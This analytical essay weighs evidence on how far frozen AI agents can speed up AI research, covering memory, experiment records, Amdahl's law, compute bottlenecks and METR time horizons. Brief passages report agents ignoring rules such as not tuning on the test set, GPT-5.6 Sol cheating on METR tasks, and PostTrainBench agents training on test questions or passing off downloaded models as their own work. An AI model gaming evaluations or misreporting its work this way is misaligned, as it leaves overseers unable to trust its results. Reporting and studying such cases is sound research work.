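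In research, instructions about how to work include "never tune on the test set" and "compare only with the properly tuned baseline". Breaking one of these triggers no error message and usually makes the results look better. The agents in the six-day shadow evaluations also neglected some of their instructions, though not necessarily for this reason.

Longer histories make the problem worse because summaries hardly grow with the material they cover. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found this in four models of different sizes. In one of the settings tested, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of users' instructions, and the share fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens. Compacting more often would give each summary less to cover, but it would also create more chances to lose something.

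A better solution is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that extracts them and adds them back after each compaction. It preserved more than 90% of the instructions without changing the model. This works because an instruction is easy to recognise when the user gives it, but an observation that will matter in three months is usually hard to tell apart from the rest.

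### Experiment records in place of experience

The best evidence that text can substitute for research experience comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, by researchers at Amazon and four universities. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments, which had used 171,862 GPU-hours. The experiments came from nine settings, each with its own model, training recipe and measure of success. Some experiments involved pretraining or post-training, and others tested ways to make a finished model generate text faster. The researchers kept records of failed experiments too, and each record describes the setting, the exact change to the code or configuration, and the result.

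They gave some of these records to Claude Opus 5, with its weights fixed, and asked it to predict the effects of changes that those records did not cover. They then compared the predicted ranking of the changes with the real one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774 across five settings. On reinforcement learning for programming, just 34 records raised it from 0.48 to 0.62. Records from other settings helped less. For five pretraining settings, 244 records from the other four raised the average correlation from 0.628 to 0.729. The correlation rose in all five, but in two the margin of error included no improvement.

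The researchers gave the same records to a simple program that predicts a change's effect from the most similar past experiments. When the records came from other settings, the correlation between its predictions and the actual effects was only 0.36, lower than Opus 5 achieved with no records. Changes involving an optimiser called Muon had mostly helped in other settings, so the program predicted that one such change would lower NanoChat's prediction error by 0.018 bits per byte. But NanoChat's standard recipe already uses Muon, and the change raised the error by 0.036, almost exactly what Opus 5 had predicted without records. Retrieving similar records can therefore mislead an agent that doesn't understand why they might not apply.

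Opus 5's better predictions led to better choices. When it had to pick three changes out of sixteen, records from the same setting reduced the gap between its best pick and the best available change by 58% on average, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%. Sixteen predictions cost about $6.30, or 5% of the price of a typical experiment in the collection.

The researchers also tested a longer search. In each of eight rounds, the model received sixteen new options, chose three to test, and then saw the results. The best gain was 15.8% larger when the model started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% larger when the 244 records came from other settings. The advantage may be modest because the version that started with none also built up records during the search. The comparison also doesn't count the work of running the earlier experiments,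 which were ten times as many as in the search itself. This hardly matters for an AI lab, which already has the results of its past experiments and only needs to save them in a usable form.

In one pretraining setting, records of local experience helped more than a stronger model or extra reasoning. The researchers compared 13 models with and without records. The weakest model with records reached a correlation of 0.638, just above the 0.621 of the strongest model without them. Extra reasoning made even less difference. Raising Opus 5's effort from the lowest level to the highest increased its correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.892.

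This result supports the view that months on a project teach things that intelligence can't replace. But it also suggests that a newcomer can learn those things by reading, because the model got the benefit of hundreds of experiments from text, within a single session and without any change to its weights.

It is uncertain how far this extends to real projects. The models in the pretraining experiments had fewer than 200 million weights, and the largest model in any setting had 7 billion. The records were also unusually tidy. All experiments in a setting started from the same recipe, so their results were comparable. In a real project the recipe changes whenever an idea works, and a result from March may no longer apply in June. The records also covered only experiments with numerical outcomes, which excludes most decisions about what to study.

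Choosing well from a list of options is also a different skill from coming up with good options. In Lin and colleagues' study, experiment records made GPT-6 Sol's proposals less likely to do harm but did not raise their average gain, so the model seems to have learned more from the records about what to avoid than about what to try.

### Finding the right entry in a long record

Models get worse at using their context as it fills up, but how much worse depends on the model and the task. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Including the inputs longer than 128,000 tokens lowered a model's overall score by 24.3% on average. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 60% for one version of GLM-4.7. Some of the average drop is due to models with shorter context windows, which saw only part of the longest inputs.

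The decline also varied by task within the same model. GPT-5.2 remained almost perfect at learning a task from examples, but its score for retrieving a specific item fell from 88 to 47.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, since the leading models tested still had good recall at 512,000 tokens. Much of the difference is probably because some recall tests are harder than others. In the *ATLAS* retrieval test, the text contains eight very similar items and the model has to find a particular one. A research log is more like the *ATLAS* test, because it may contain forty entries about failed runs that differ in one or two settings.

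Yen and colleagues found that models had more trouble keeping track of something that changes many times, such as the contents of a file after a long series of edits, and learning a pattern from many observations. Performance on both declined as inputs grew, by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol often did no better than crude guessing rules at following balls under cups or coins moving between piles.

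The test made tracking harder than it would be for a real agent, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code. A real agent could track the coins with a few lines of code, and could use version control to check the current state of a file. But there is no such program for working out which of a project's conclusions still hold after someone finds a bug in the evaluation.

The results on learning patterns are harder to reconcile with the finding that experiment records helped Opus 5 even when there were hundreds of them. Part of the reason may be that Opus 5 is newer than the models in *LEAPS*. It had also learned a great deal about training language models before it read the records, so it only had to adjust its expectations. Some of the patterns in *LEAPS*, such as the habits of an invented rock-paper-scissors player, have to be learned from scratch. If this difference in prior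 knowledge is the main reason, long contexts should work best for research that stays close to what the model has already learned.

### Learning over a series of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* tests whether agents improve with experience. An agent works through 12 to 120 related problems in the same environment, such as a codebase or a company's sales data. The environment has hidden regularities that the agent could discover and use in later problems. In one task, the agent answers questions about a database with obscure column names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works out these details early needs fewer queries for later questions.

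A clever model might do well on all the problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its history and once with its memory wiped before every problem. They calculate

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If an agent scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%.

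That is about what the best system achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 25.4% with its history simply left in the context. Special memory systems mostly did worse and sometimes cost more, as the results for one model, GPT-5.4, show:

| How GPT-5.4 kept its history | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which retrieves ten short memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
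| Codex, with automatic compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which updates a set of lessons after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The margins of error are wide, about nine points either way for the full history, and Codex had only one run. Still, the notepad's poor result is a concern because the notepad is the closest of these to an ordinary research log. Notes did better with Sonnet 4.6, which gained 18.2%. That system was the best at carrying lessons over when the environment changed, but it adapted less well to what was new.

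The codebase task is the most similar to AI research, and agents learned little from it. Four of the twelve systems scored lower with their history than without it. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Parth Asawa gives the example of a coding agent that may run 60 commands to find its way around a codebase, then do the same again in the next session. A person would have a rough picture of the code after one or two tasks.

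In some failures, the agent had stored useful evidence but did not use it. One agent estimated survival rates for groups of patients from a series of medical studies. Its notes from earlier studies contained useful evidence on groups that a later study did not cover, but it decided that those groups did not apply and submitted the same figures for 28 of the 36 groups.

Another agent, forecasting furniture sales, overreacted to the latest feedback. After one round, it concluded it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York and predicted almost no change for five years. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated them and predicted growth of about 16% a year. Its overall score had barely changed between the two rounds, from 0.945 to 0.936. Other agents stuck to their first impressions. Asawa says some kept using what they had learned about a database after being told that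 its structure had changed.

The experiment records may have worked better because somebody had already decided what to record. Each record paired a specific change with a measured result. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the agents had to work out for themselves which parts of their experience they could learn from.

These results are from models released by spring 2026, and newer ones are probably better. According to Asawa, Anthropic used the benchmark in June to show that Fable learned more from its own notes than Opus or Sonnet did. He expects the more brittle failures of such systems to disappear during 2026. In the long run he would bet on changing the weights, because that also changes what an agent thinks of trying next. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, so the benchmark results can't yet show whether he is right.

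### What a log holds and what a person retains

A log and a researcher's memory have different strengths, and the log is better in some respects that matter a good deal.

| | Research log | Researcher after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Exact settings and scores | Complete, if the scaffold saves them | Mostly forgotten |
| Reasons for decisions | Only those that somebody wrote down | Usually the main ones, sometimes distorted |
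| Connections with earlier work | The agent has to search, or have the entry in its window | Often come to mind unprompted |
| Conclusions that have changed | Old and new entries sit side by side | The new view mostly replaces the old one |
| Sharing | Every copy of the agent can read it at once | Takes many conversations |

Perfect records help a model that has to rank hundreds of possible changes, although forgetting exact numbers does researchers little harm because they can look them up. Sharing results among agents may matter even more. Agents in the nine-target efficiency searches built on one another's discoveries through code and short descriptions. A lab with a thousand agents could share each result with all of them within minutes, which no group of people can do.

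Unprompted recall is harder to replace. A researcher who sees an odd score in August may immediately remember the data fault in April, but an agent would have to suspect that the log contained an explanation before searching for one. A lab could get around this by having helper agents read all the notes whenever a result looked surprising and report anything relevant. Six months of notes come to about 1.3 million tokens, which two or three agents could split between them. This would cost much less than a wasted training run, although the helpers would still have to recognise the connection.

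Outdated conclusions may do more damage, because one mistake can affect many later decisions. Suppose the agent discovers that its evaluation has been cutting off long documents. Every earlier conclusion about sparse attention is now in doubt, including the decision to drop variant B. A person who remembers being surprised by variant B's score might go back to it without being asked. An agent could do the same if each log entry listed the code and data it depended on, so that a program could flag every result the bug had affected. People also forget to recheck old results, so an agent with a well-organised log might even do better.

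Such a system still relies on someone recording the right things. A researcher watching a training run may notice that the loss is slightly more jagged than usual, think nothing of it, and recall it two months later when it turns out to matter. An agent could save the whole loss curve, but it would need some reason to look at it again. If it noted everything that seemed slightly unusual, the log would soon be too long to read in one go, and the one useful note would be hard to find among thousands.

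## How much faster does research go if people still set its direction?

Suppose frozen models never become good at setting the direction of research, so people still choose the problems and judge the results while agents do the rest. The overall speedup then depends heavily on how much of the work people keep. *Amdahl's law*, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to describe computers, makes this precise.

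Take a project that used to need 100 days of work, 90 of them on tasks that agents can now do ten times as fast. Those tasks shrink to 9 days, the other 10 days stay the same, and the project takes 19 days. It goes about 5.3 times as fast as before. If agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so no improvement to that 90% can make the whole more than ten times as fast. In general,

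speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*),

where *h* is the share of the original work that stays with people and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes.

| Share left to people | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making the agents another ten times faster makes research more than five times as fast if people keep 1% of the work, but adds almost nothing if they keep half. An economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between more efficient AI, which gets more research out of each chip, and more capable AI, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

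Frozen weights can increase that share, because somebody has to supply what the agents have not retained. If the team in the example spends five extra days explaining past decisions to its agents, the project takes 24 days, the speed-up drops from 5.3 to 4.2, and the ceiling drops from 10 to 6.7. The team could run several projects at once to avoid sitting idle while agents work, but if each project needs 10 days of direction, the team still can't direct more than ten in 100 days.

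### Experiments still need chips

Amdahl's law, used this way, covers only labour. A lab also has a limited amount of experiment compute, and a faster researcher still has to wait for runs to finish. Economists often combine two inputs like these with a *constant-elasticity* formula:

research = [*a* × labour^ρ + (1 − *a*) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here labour and compute are multiples of their starting levels, and *a* is the weight on labour. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Suppose the weights are equal, the elasticity is 0.5 and the lab gets ten times the labour with no extra compute. Then ρ is −1, and

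research = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8.

Unlimited labour would only double the research. Other elasticities give very different answers:

| Elasticity | Research from 10 times the labour | Research from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

An elasticity near 0 means research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers don't help without extra compute. At 1, the formula becomes labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. More labour then always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

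Labour and compute together limit how much research speeds up. If people still do 10% of the work and agents do the rest ten times as fast, the lab has the equivalent of 5.3 times its old labour. With fixed compute, it does 1.7 times as much research at an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.3 times as much at an elasticity of 1. If the lab also doubles its experiment compute, it does 2.9 times as much research at an elasticity of 0.5.

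### The disputed elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity from data on AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as frontier models grow, the elasticity came out at about zero, meaning that labour could hardly substitute for compute. There was too little data on wages and research compute to tell which model was right.

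The choice between the two models depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. If small runs are a good guide to large ones, researchers can save compute by testing ideas at small scale, picking better experiments and stopping hopeless runs early. Meta's agent did some of this when it matched a 24-hour result in about 15 hours by choosing which programs to run. But programs that had won ten-minute searches fell behind the original after an hour. Researchers will only be able to see the value of some ideas in large runs, which need a lot of compute however much labour is added.

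Experience inside the companies should also help settle the question. According to Lorica, METR's investigation of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That suggests the elasticity is not close to zero, at least while the company's compute keeps growing. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

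Other inputs could run short too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data, compute for training new models and compute for running the AI researchers. A lab that moves chips from experiments to AI researchers gains labour but can run fewer experiments.

### Progress without taste

Anthropic argues that AI research could keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good research taste. Breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in Anthropic's account most progress between them is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work. If people set the direction, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude does nearly everything else, each person can steer far more research than before. Anthropic calls this a conservative reading of its evidence and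 says it "still implies compounding acceleration".

Amdahl's law supports part of this argument. If people keep 5% of the work, labour can become up to 20 times as productive, which is an enormous gain for a lab with enough chips. But if that share stays fixed, research stops accelerating once it reaches this limit. For research to keep accelerating for long, people would have to set directions more quickly, or their share of the work would have to keep shrinking. Anthropic's less conservative reading is that the share will shrink, because Claude's research taste is improving as well.

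The argument also depends on how much of the progress at the frontier is incremental. Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the shadow evaluations, point out that nobody knows. A company could find out more by listing the changes that made its latest model better than the previous one, estimating how much each contributed, and recording who had each idea and how they came to it. No AI company has published such a list.

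Some evidence supports Anthropic's view. The human experts in TasteVal made good progress mostly by combining published methods, and Karpathy's agent found 20 useful changes to a training program just by trying hundreds. But a lot of research falls between fixing what breaks and inventing the transformer. SDPO, the training method in Epoch AI's test, is an ordinary research advance, and agents working alone achieved only a small part of its gain. If methods like SDPO account for much of the progress, more of that progress depends on people than the hours they spend on it would suggest.

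### What developers gain, and what they think they gain

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up programmers. It had 16 experienced developers list tasks on their own open-source projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study and 4% less time for the newcomers. Both margins of error include no effect.

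METR thinks these results probably understate the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. The experiment therefore missed some of the work on which AI helps most. Timing had also become unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Because these problems are severe, METR calls the results only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

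No later trial has compared working with current agents to working without AI. METR's experiment with a training script compared Fable 5 with an older model, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working by hand.

Surveys give larger numbers. METR questioned 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistakes in self-estimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

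The size of the error in the 2025 trial does not apply to 2026, since people now have more experience with agents and the agents are far better. But the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

Epoch AI examined finished work instead of relying on people's impressions. It estimated how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each day's contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among 41 regular contributors, the share of days with at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 24 hours' worth rose from under 1% to 8%. This suggests a large gain on some days and a smaller one on most, although Epoch AI says the data don't show that AI caused it.

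### Checking the work

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law in code review. Suppose an engineer used to spend one hour of an eight-hour day reading colleagues' code. If everyone now produces eight times as much code and the engineer reads it as carefully as before, review takes the whole day, and output can't grow any further even if Claude writes code faster.

Tests are a poor substitute for reading the code because they catch only some mistakes. When METR (2025) had an agent attempt a few of the tasks from its first trial, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Anthropic's staff think Claude's code has since caught up with human code, which should make skimming it safer. Companies that skim too early may have problems later. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites findings by DORA, a research programme on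 software delivery, that link AI use to both faster delivery and less stable software.

Anthropic's automated reviewer does part of this work, but it would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents. Reviewing research is even harder, because the reviewer must judge whether a result is real or just came from the luckiest of many runs.

Frozen models create extra work for reviewers. A junior colleague who is told once that a comparison was unfair will usually remember it next time, but a frozen agent will repeat the mistake in a later session unless the scaffold has saved the correction and the agent applies it. Reviewers can deal with common mistakes by adding rules to a shared file, which helps every copy of the agent at once. They have to keep checking for mistakes that are hard to turn into rules.

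### How fast research goes now

Most estimates for late 2026 start from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

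METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. One way to apply that share is to calculate 2^0.8, which puts the speed-up due to AI at about 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of 1.7. New training techniques are another possible explanation for the acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But METR's comparison period already included more than a year of such models, so they probably explain less of the latest change.

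Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a stronger objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but the compute used for experiments is a separate input. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips produce some of the progress. Tadepalli calculates that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Half of a doubling, calculated as before, is a speed-up of 1.4. Some of the extra chips were presumably worth buying only because agents could use them, so whether their contribution counts as AI's is partly a matter of definition.

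The estimates also imply very different things about how much of the work people still do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that labour would have to become four times as fast for AI progress to go 1.75 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, people could then be doing no more than a quarter of the original work at their old speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a much larger figure for a full doubling of progress:

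1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure may be about ten.

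Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which seems consistent with this. But if labour were ten times as fast, people could be doing at most 10% of the original work at their old speed. In July, Claude led only about 26% of Anthropic's research and development. Even if that part took people no time, they would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before. Agents help with most of it, so this isn't impossible, but that is a lot to expect from work that people still lead. Growth in experiment compute would explain the same progress with a smaller gain in labour.

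Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, worked in the opposite direction, starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge. If coding took half of a researcher's time and code output rose eightfold, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output per researcher. This result depends much more on whether the extra code is useful than on the elasticity between coding and other work, which hardly changes it. If AI needs nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the gain falls to about 2 times. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5. With compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula for research as a whole (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45) converts the 2.8 into a speed-up of 1.77. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions, and the figures date from July.

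Anthropic treats it as a warning threshold if AI doubles the company's overall pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Some informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

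The evidence is consistent with AI making Anthropic's research between 1.2 and 2.4 times as fast in late 2026. Those limits come from applying METR's 80% to 1.3 and 3, two figures that would not have surprised METR. A figure between 1.4 and 1.8 fits most of the estimates, with the lower end more likely if experiment compute accounted for much of the progress. Other companies may be seeing smaller gains, and nobody has published a comparable investigation of them. The range is based mainly on progress in well-specified tasks, so the speed-up could be smaller for abilities that are harder to test.

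## Can learning happen between model generations instead of within one?

A frozen model that spends four months on AI research finishes with the same weights it started with. But the company keeps what the model produced and can use it to build the next one. Toner and colleagues note that leading AI companies have started to work this way, with each generation of systems contributing to the next. A complete loop would have five steps:

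1. A frozen model, A, does research, with or without human help.
2. The scaffold saves A's code, its results and its transcripts, which record what it read, wrote and ran.
3. The company picks out the useful records and trains model B on them, using any better training methods that A found.
4. The company tests B and gives it A's job.
5. B continues from A's code and notes, and its own records go towards model C.

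No model in this loop learns on the job, but the lab still gets better AI researchers every few months because it keeps replacing its models with newer ones. AISI adds that each model has more influence on its successor as AI systems take over more of the work.

### Methods and experience

A's work can improve B through better methods. If A finds a better learning-rate schedule and the company uses it to train B, B will be more capable, even if it knows nothing about the schedule. *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归* (程, July 2026) reported that OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise its GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips. This cut the cost of running models for users by 20%. Any later model that runs on those kernels will also cost less to run.

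B can also learn from transcripts of A's work. These show how A handled a crash or a strange score, and training on them can make B respond similarly. Like any attempt to train unwritten know-how into a model, this depends on having good examples.

Better methods don't depend on continual learning, because they accumulate in code and the model doesn't have to remember them. Recorded experience might substitute for months of learning on the job, because training on it can put lessons from particular projects into the weights, but those lessons only become available with the next model generation.

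### How old the newest knowledge is

Suppose a company releases a model every four months, and each model's training data ends three months before its release. On release day, the newest knowledge in the weights is three months old. Just before the next model replaces it, that knowledge is seven months old. Over the model's time in use,

average age = gap before release + half the time between releases = 3 + 4/2 = 5 months.

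Suppose a sparse attention project runs from the start of January to the end of June, at a company that releases models on the first day of January, May and September. The January model's training data ended in October, so its weights contain nothing about the project. The May model's data ended on 1 February, so it has learned from the first month's work. The September model has learned from the first five months, but it arrives two months after the project has finished. While the project is running, notes have to cover whatever the current model hasn't learned about it.

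Training does limit how long those notes become. If an agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, as assumed earlier, it writes about 220,000 tokens a month. The notes not yet trained into the weights would grow from 0.65 million tokens on release day to 1.5 million just before the next release, then shrink again. Without training, they would reach 7.8 million tokens after three years. The agent would still need to keep its old notes, because training may not preserve exact settings and scores.

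The delay depends on how the company works:

| Time between releases | Gap between end of data and release | Average age of newest knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 1 week | 1 week | About 10 days |

Some real gaps are shorter than four months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A company's own researchers can also start using a model before the public does, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. And a company could add recent records during post-training, long after it has fixed the pretraining data. In *AI 2027*, the company eventually updates its model every day, faster than in the last row. At speeds like these, replacing a model would differ little in practice from letting it learn.

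### Which research can wait five months

Five months between model generations is quick for learning general research skills, since a doctoral student might need several years to learn as many. An agent that stops exploring after five hours, or doesn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs, will make the same mistake on every project. If the next model learns to avoid that mistake, the lesson will be useful for years.

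Waiting for the next model generation doesn't matter much for decisions with slow feedback either. If it takes a year to find out whether a research programme was worth starting, a human researcher learns the lesson after 12 months, and it reaches a model's weights after about 17. At the other extreme, someone has to fix a crashed training run within hours, and an agent can usually learn what it needs for that in a single session.

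The delay does most harm when each step takes a few weeks and depends on a thorough grasp of the step before. Suppose that in February a team develops a new way to describe what attention layers do, then builds a second idea on it in March and a third in April. A frozen agent can keep up if it can understand the February idea well enough by reading about it, but Byrnes's argument about linear algebra implies that for some ideas reading is not enough. If each idea had to be in the weights before an agent could develop the next, three releases a year would allow at most three steps a year. Whether learning between generations is enough could depend on how much of AI research proceeds in steps like these, and nobody has measured that.

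### From four minutes to a working week

METR's *time horizons* are some of the best evidence that abilities can grow quickly across models that are each frozen. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it. METR pays people to attempt well over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each model six times on every task. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

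chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
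| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported in November 2026 | About one working week |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's June report. The one for Opus 4.5 is from Cotra, who now works at METR. The latest is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information on METR's November update and gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

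None of these models changed its weights during the test, so the growth came from training new models. The table doesn't show how much of that growth came from the loop, because human researchers, larger training runs and new reinforcement learning methods also contributed. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the newer models gained from records of the older ones.

The test also leaves out the knowledge that continual learning is supposed to supply. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and models, and compares the models with people who are new to the work, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knew the project might finish a "12-hour" task much sooner. The longer tasks do require some memory, but no more than an agent can keep in its context. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems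 that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### How far to trust the horizons

These estimates are uncertain. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks that long. In May 2026, METR warned that its results were unreliable above 16 hours. Cheating later made the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. According to Research & Development World, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR said none of its estimates for Sol was robust. Newsroom America reports that Kinniment and colleagues added tasks for the November update that should take people far longer. This should help with the shortage of long tasks but not with the cheating.

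The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

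Each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Growth from 4 minutes to 12 hours is about seven and a half doublings, and nearly three of those fall below 30 minutes. The early part of the table therefore probably exaggerates the improvement, while the later part understates it.

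Progress on real work may also be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's trend using a broader index of AI capabilities. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Missing project knowledge could explain part of the gap too, although Naam's comparison can't separate it from the other causes.

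### Models that train other models

For the loop to run with little human help, models must also be able to train other models. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests a small version of this. An agent gets a model that has only been pretrained, a target such as mathematics or programming, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score. The benchmark covers four models and seven targets. The best agent in the original study averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the models before post-training and 51.1% for their developers' own post-trained versions.

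Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The developers were not limited to ten hours on one GPU, but their versions have to be good at many tasks, while the agents can specialise in one. On a test of calling software functions, GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of the models to 89%, higher than the official version scored. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded as their own work.

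Newer models are better at post-training other models. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, scored 4.5% before post-training and 44.8% in its official version. GPT-5.5 raised the untrained model's score to 27.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 36.5%, closing 57% and 79% of the gap to the official version. Sol's version beat the official one at calling functions but scored only 13.6% on a test of difficult open-ended requests, where the official version scored 49.2%.

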